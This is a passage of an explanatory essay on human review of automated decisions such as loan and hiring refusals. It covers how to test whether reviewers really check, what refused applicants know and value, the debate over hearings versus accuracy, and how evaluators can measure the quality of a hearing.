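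A system can also be accurate while its reviewers are inattentive, and its accuracy may be partly why, as with airport screeners who rarely see a weapon. Their inattention does little harm until something goes wrong with the data, as it did in Allegheny County. If staff there had stopped reading the files, they would have passed those errors on to families.

An inspector can use a known fault in an automated system to test whether staff are checking its decisions. Suppose a lender's system normally gets 2% of its refusals wrong, and a database error raises this to 10% for a month. If loan officers overruled 1% of refusals both before and during the fault, they were probably not checking. If the rate rose to 7%, they noticed most of the additional errors, provided that the extra overrides were of faulty refusals.

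## What affected people report, and interests that error rates leave out

An organisation's logs can show whether a reviewer opened a file, but an inspector has to ask the refused applicant whether anyone listened to him. Researchers have mostly put such questions to people reading about hypothetical decisions, not to people a bank or employer has just refused. Their studies cover both human involvement before a decision and review on request, and participants often value the two differently.

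### Knowing about the right and using it

Refused applicants will ask for a review only if they know they can, think it is worth trying and aren't afraid to. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of applicants for public services in the United States and India, found that marginalised applicants needed an explanation of a refusal before they could contest it, but that an explanation was not enough because fear of contesting and a lack of legal knowledge also held them back.

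Surveys of the general public measure what people imagine they would do. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report by the American research organisation RAND, found that respondents were slightly more likely to say they would take legal steps over a bad decision by an algorithm than over one by a human. Real behaviour may be quite different, since patients and their doctors appeal only slightly more than one in ten Medicare Advantage refusals.

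Evaluators can measure awareness better by questioning people who recently received an automated refusal. In the lender example, 1,800 refused applicants didn't ask for a review, and 200 of them were wrongly refused. Suppose the lender interviews 600 of the 1,800 at random, and a panel re-decides their files and finds 67 wrong refusals. If 40 of those 67 people didn't know they could ask for a review, a clearer letter might reach up to 60% of the wrongly refused people who don't ask, give or take 12 points. If most of them knew and expected to lose, the letter would change little. Some people claim to know about rights they have never heard of, so the interviewer can also ask about an invented right and count how many people say they recognise it.

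### What makes a refusal seem fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people recruited online about Kim, whose bank had turned down a loan for a house or a holiday. The story varied at random in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human expert oversaw the software, and whether Kim could contest the result. Participants rated the process on a scale from −3 to 3.

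The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explained about 14% of the variation in ratings left after accounting for the other factors. Human oversight explained almost none, and the data favoured no effect over some effect by about seven to one. In exploratory comparisons, oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias.

Even when Kim could contest the decision, participants on average didn't think that Kim had a voice in the process. The average rating of Kim's voice was −1.84 when Kim could not contest the decision, and −0.81 or −0.65 when Kim could, depending on the kind of appeal. Ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome were below −1 in every version. Of the 133 people whose version contained no explanation, 115 commented that the bank should give a detailed one.

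Two years later, in a related study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a clear effect of human involvement. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 others a scenario in which a city searches for illegal holiday rentals. In one version software decided alone, and in the other it flagged suspicious rentals and a human made the final decision. Participants rated the human and software together as more able than software alone, and the process as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Human involvement explained 32% of the variation in perceived ability and 18% in perceived benevolence, though even with a human the average benevolence rating was negative (−0.49, against −1.68 for software alone).

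Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the different results. Kim's bank used a human to supervise the software, while the city's official evaluated what the software had flagged and made the decision. Since the cases were invented, participants couldn't know whether the official was competent. They inferred ability from the presence of a human, which the experiments in earlier sections suggest is risky.

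### What job seekers would trade for accuracy

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people value review because it corrects errors. They had 1,919 American job seekers each make eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and the safeguards they offered. This design, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature raises the chance that people choose a system.

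| Feature of the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, a human decides | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, a human decides among the rest | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| 10% wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 |

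The baseline for the first two rows is a system in which AI decides alone. Adding a human to the decision changed people's choices about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 of every 100 qualified applicants.

The effect of a re-review averaged 15.6 points and hardly changed between a 10% and a 30% error rate, with a change of more than 3 points in either direction ruled out. If applicants valued a re-review only for the mistakes it could correct, the effect should have tripled, from about 8 points to about 23. Wang and colleagues read the result as consistent with applicants valuing the procedure partly for its own sake.

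There are other explanations. The participants knew that a re-review was available but not how well it worked, so they may have trusted it less as the error rate rose. They may also have assumed that a company that offers re-reviews makes fewer mistakes than stated. The choices were hypothetical and the re-review required nothing of them, whereas real applicants would have to write a letter and wait.

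The first two rows of the table also matter for Article 22. If AI screens first, no human sees the people it rejects, and the British regulator treats the decisions about them as solely automated. Job seekers still gave the employer credit for involving a human. They valued this system only 3 points less than one in which a human sees everyone, and the gap did not grow with the error rate.

### Where perceived fairness and protection part

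Psychologists have found that people value having a say even when it has little or no effect on the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could state their view, even when it came too late to affect the decision. They also cite research from 2018 in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment was too small to improve them noticeably. The Zurich students who could adjust estimates were more confident but less accurate.

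Oversight can also help people without their noticing. The people who read about Kim gave no credit for oversight, and presumably would have given none even if the overseer had corrected a third of the bank's errors, because they could not have seen the corrections. A lender that re-examines uncontested refusals without telling applicants may help more people than one that offers a friendly phone call and changes nothing, yet still score worse in a survey.

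People may also want a human reviewer for reasons that don't improve decisions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to influence them more easily. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Such influence is useful when an applicant sends a receipt for a repaid debt, but harmful if the reviewer gives way to whoever writes the most confident letter.

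The preference for a human isn't absolute. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 study of review processes found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who did it. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey of about 4,000 people whose choices depended on cost, errors and speed, and more of them wanted a human as the stakes rose. Because these preferences vary so much with the question asked, a survey can't settle whether the law should guarantee a human.

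### Is a hearing worth an error?

Comparing human intervention with the automated baseline means judging it by the number of wrong decisions. Some lawyers and philosophers think this is the wrong test, because a person is owed a hearing even if hearings make decisions slightly worse. Others think the test is right and a person is owed the more accurate process, whether human or automated.

In favor of a human hearing, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to make and may never be. They say automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an officer's decision based on why a borrower fell behind differs in kind from a software decision based on the number of missed payments. They concede that humans often perform badly when they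 review algorithmic output.

Every rule has exceptions. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging whether a rule learned from data respects this by considering how individualised the rule is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it can do. Many people seem to worry about being judged by generalisation. In three experiments by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, participants raised this concern about algorithmic decisions, along with concerns about arbitrariness and indignity.

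The best-known argument for putting accuracy first comes from the American legal scholar Aziz Huq. He accepts that automation has flaws but, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". He sees no reason to prefer a human decision-maker unless machine errors are harder to remedy than human ones. He also accepts that people may make some decisions better than software can.

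An essay in Psyche makes a similar case against individual appeals. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and human reviewers wrongly raise those grades, the appeals add errors. The essay proposes replacing the claim to a correct decision with a claim to be treated by a "well-calibrated instrument", and having reviews examine the tool's overall performance.

A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the borrowers it rates as 20% likely to default do default. Calibration alone is a weak protection, because a score that gave every borrower the same average risk would also be well calibrated. The bank's score could be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about the applicant whose file still lists a debt she has repaid, and a better model next year would not get her the car.

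Those who put accuracy first can reply that she needs a way to correct her file, which doesn't have to involve a human. Software could read the receipt and run the application again. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, notes that few of them considered whether human review suits algorithmic errors, given that existing procedures developed around human errors. But it expects automated review to meet the same objections about dignity and individual justice as the original decision. The two sides then disagree about whether being considered by a person has any value beyond the corrections it produces, which error rates can't settle.

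Accuracy also matters to people who never wanted a hearing. The loan officers described earlier corrected 100 wrong refusals but introduced 60 new ones, so 60 applicants lost loans that the system would have given them. It would be odd to tell those applicants that the officers' attention was a form of respect. This objection is strong against human involvement before a decision, which applicants can't decline, but weaker against intervention on request, which applicants choose and which seldom leaves them with a worse decision.

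It is harder to say whether accountability counts for or against human review. A human reviewer gives the applicant someone who can answer for the decision, but Green warns that the reviewer may be blamed for a faulty system.

Even someone who puts the hearing first needs the automated baseline to see how many errors the hearing adds. In the lender example, review on request and review of every refusal both left 630 errors, so if both kinds of error count equally, the lender could look at 1,800 more people's files without losing accuracy. If instead a review of 200 refusals added five errors on balance, people who support it would have to accept one more wrong decision for every 40 people heard. Some would find that reasonable for a benefit claim but excessive for a car loan.

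### Measuring the quality of a hearing

Several of these interests can be measured, at least in part.

| Interest | What an evaluator can measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Whether the reply deals with the applicant's main point, and how applicants rate their voice and influence | Whether the reviewer gave the point honest weight |
| Reasons | Whether applicants can name the deciding fact and what would change the result | Whether a human reviewer's stated reason was the real one |
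| Time to answer | Share of all requests answered within a month | How much the wait cost each person |
| Someone to answer for the decision | Whether the reply names an employee who can change the result | Whether that employee should bear the blame |
| Dignity | Whether people felt respected | Whether they were |

Yurrita and colleagues asked people to rate separately voice, influence, consistency, bias, the factors used, the chance of correction and ethics. Separate ratings are more useful than one overall score because the appeal improved the rating for correction far more than the rating for voice.

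People tend to rate a procedure more highly if they got what they wanted, so an evaluator who questions everyone after a review will partly measure the reversal rate. To avoid this, she can randomly assign applicants to either a phone call with the reviewer or the usual written procedure, then compare the ratings of those whose refusals stood. This works only if the call doesn't change who wins. If it does, she has to compare everyone and report the reversals as well. With answers as spread out as those in the holiday-rental study, about 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on a seven-point scale. The trial of reviewers' accuracy described earlier would need more cases and an expert panel, so organisations may be tempted to measure only how people feel, which is cheaper.

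The reasons given for a decision are easier to test when software made it than when a person did. If a loan refusal letter cites an unpaid debt, an evaluator can delete the debt from a copy of the file and run the system again. If the system still refuses the loan, the letter's explanation was incomplete. The evaluator can't do this with a loan officer, who will remember the file, but can give the edited copy to another officer.

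Measures of waiting time need to include people who are still waiting. Suppose 200 people ask a lender to review an automated decision. The lender answers 150 of them within a month, after three weeks on average, and the other 50 have heard nothing after ten weeks. It could truthfully report an average response time of three weeks, even though it answered only 75% of the requests within the month that the GDPR normally allows.
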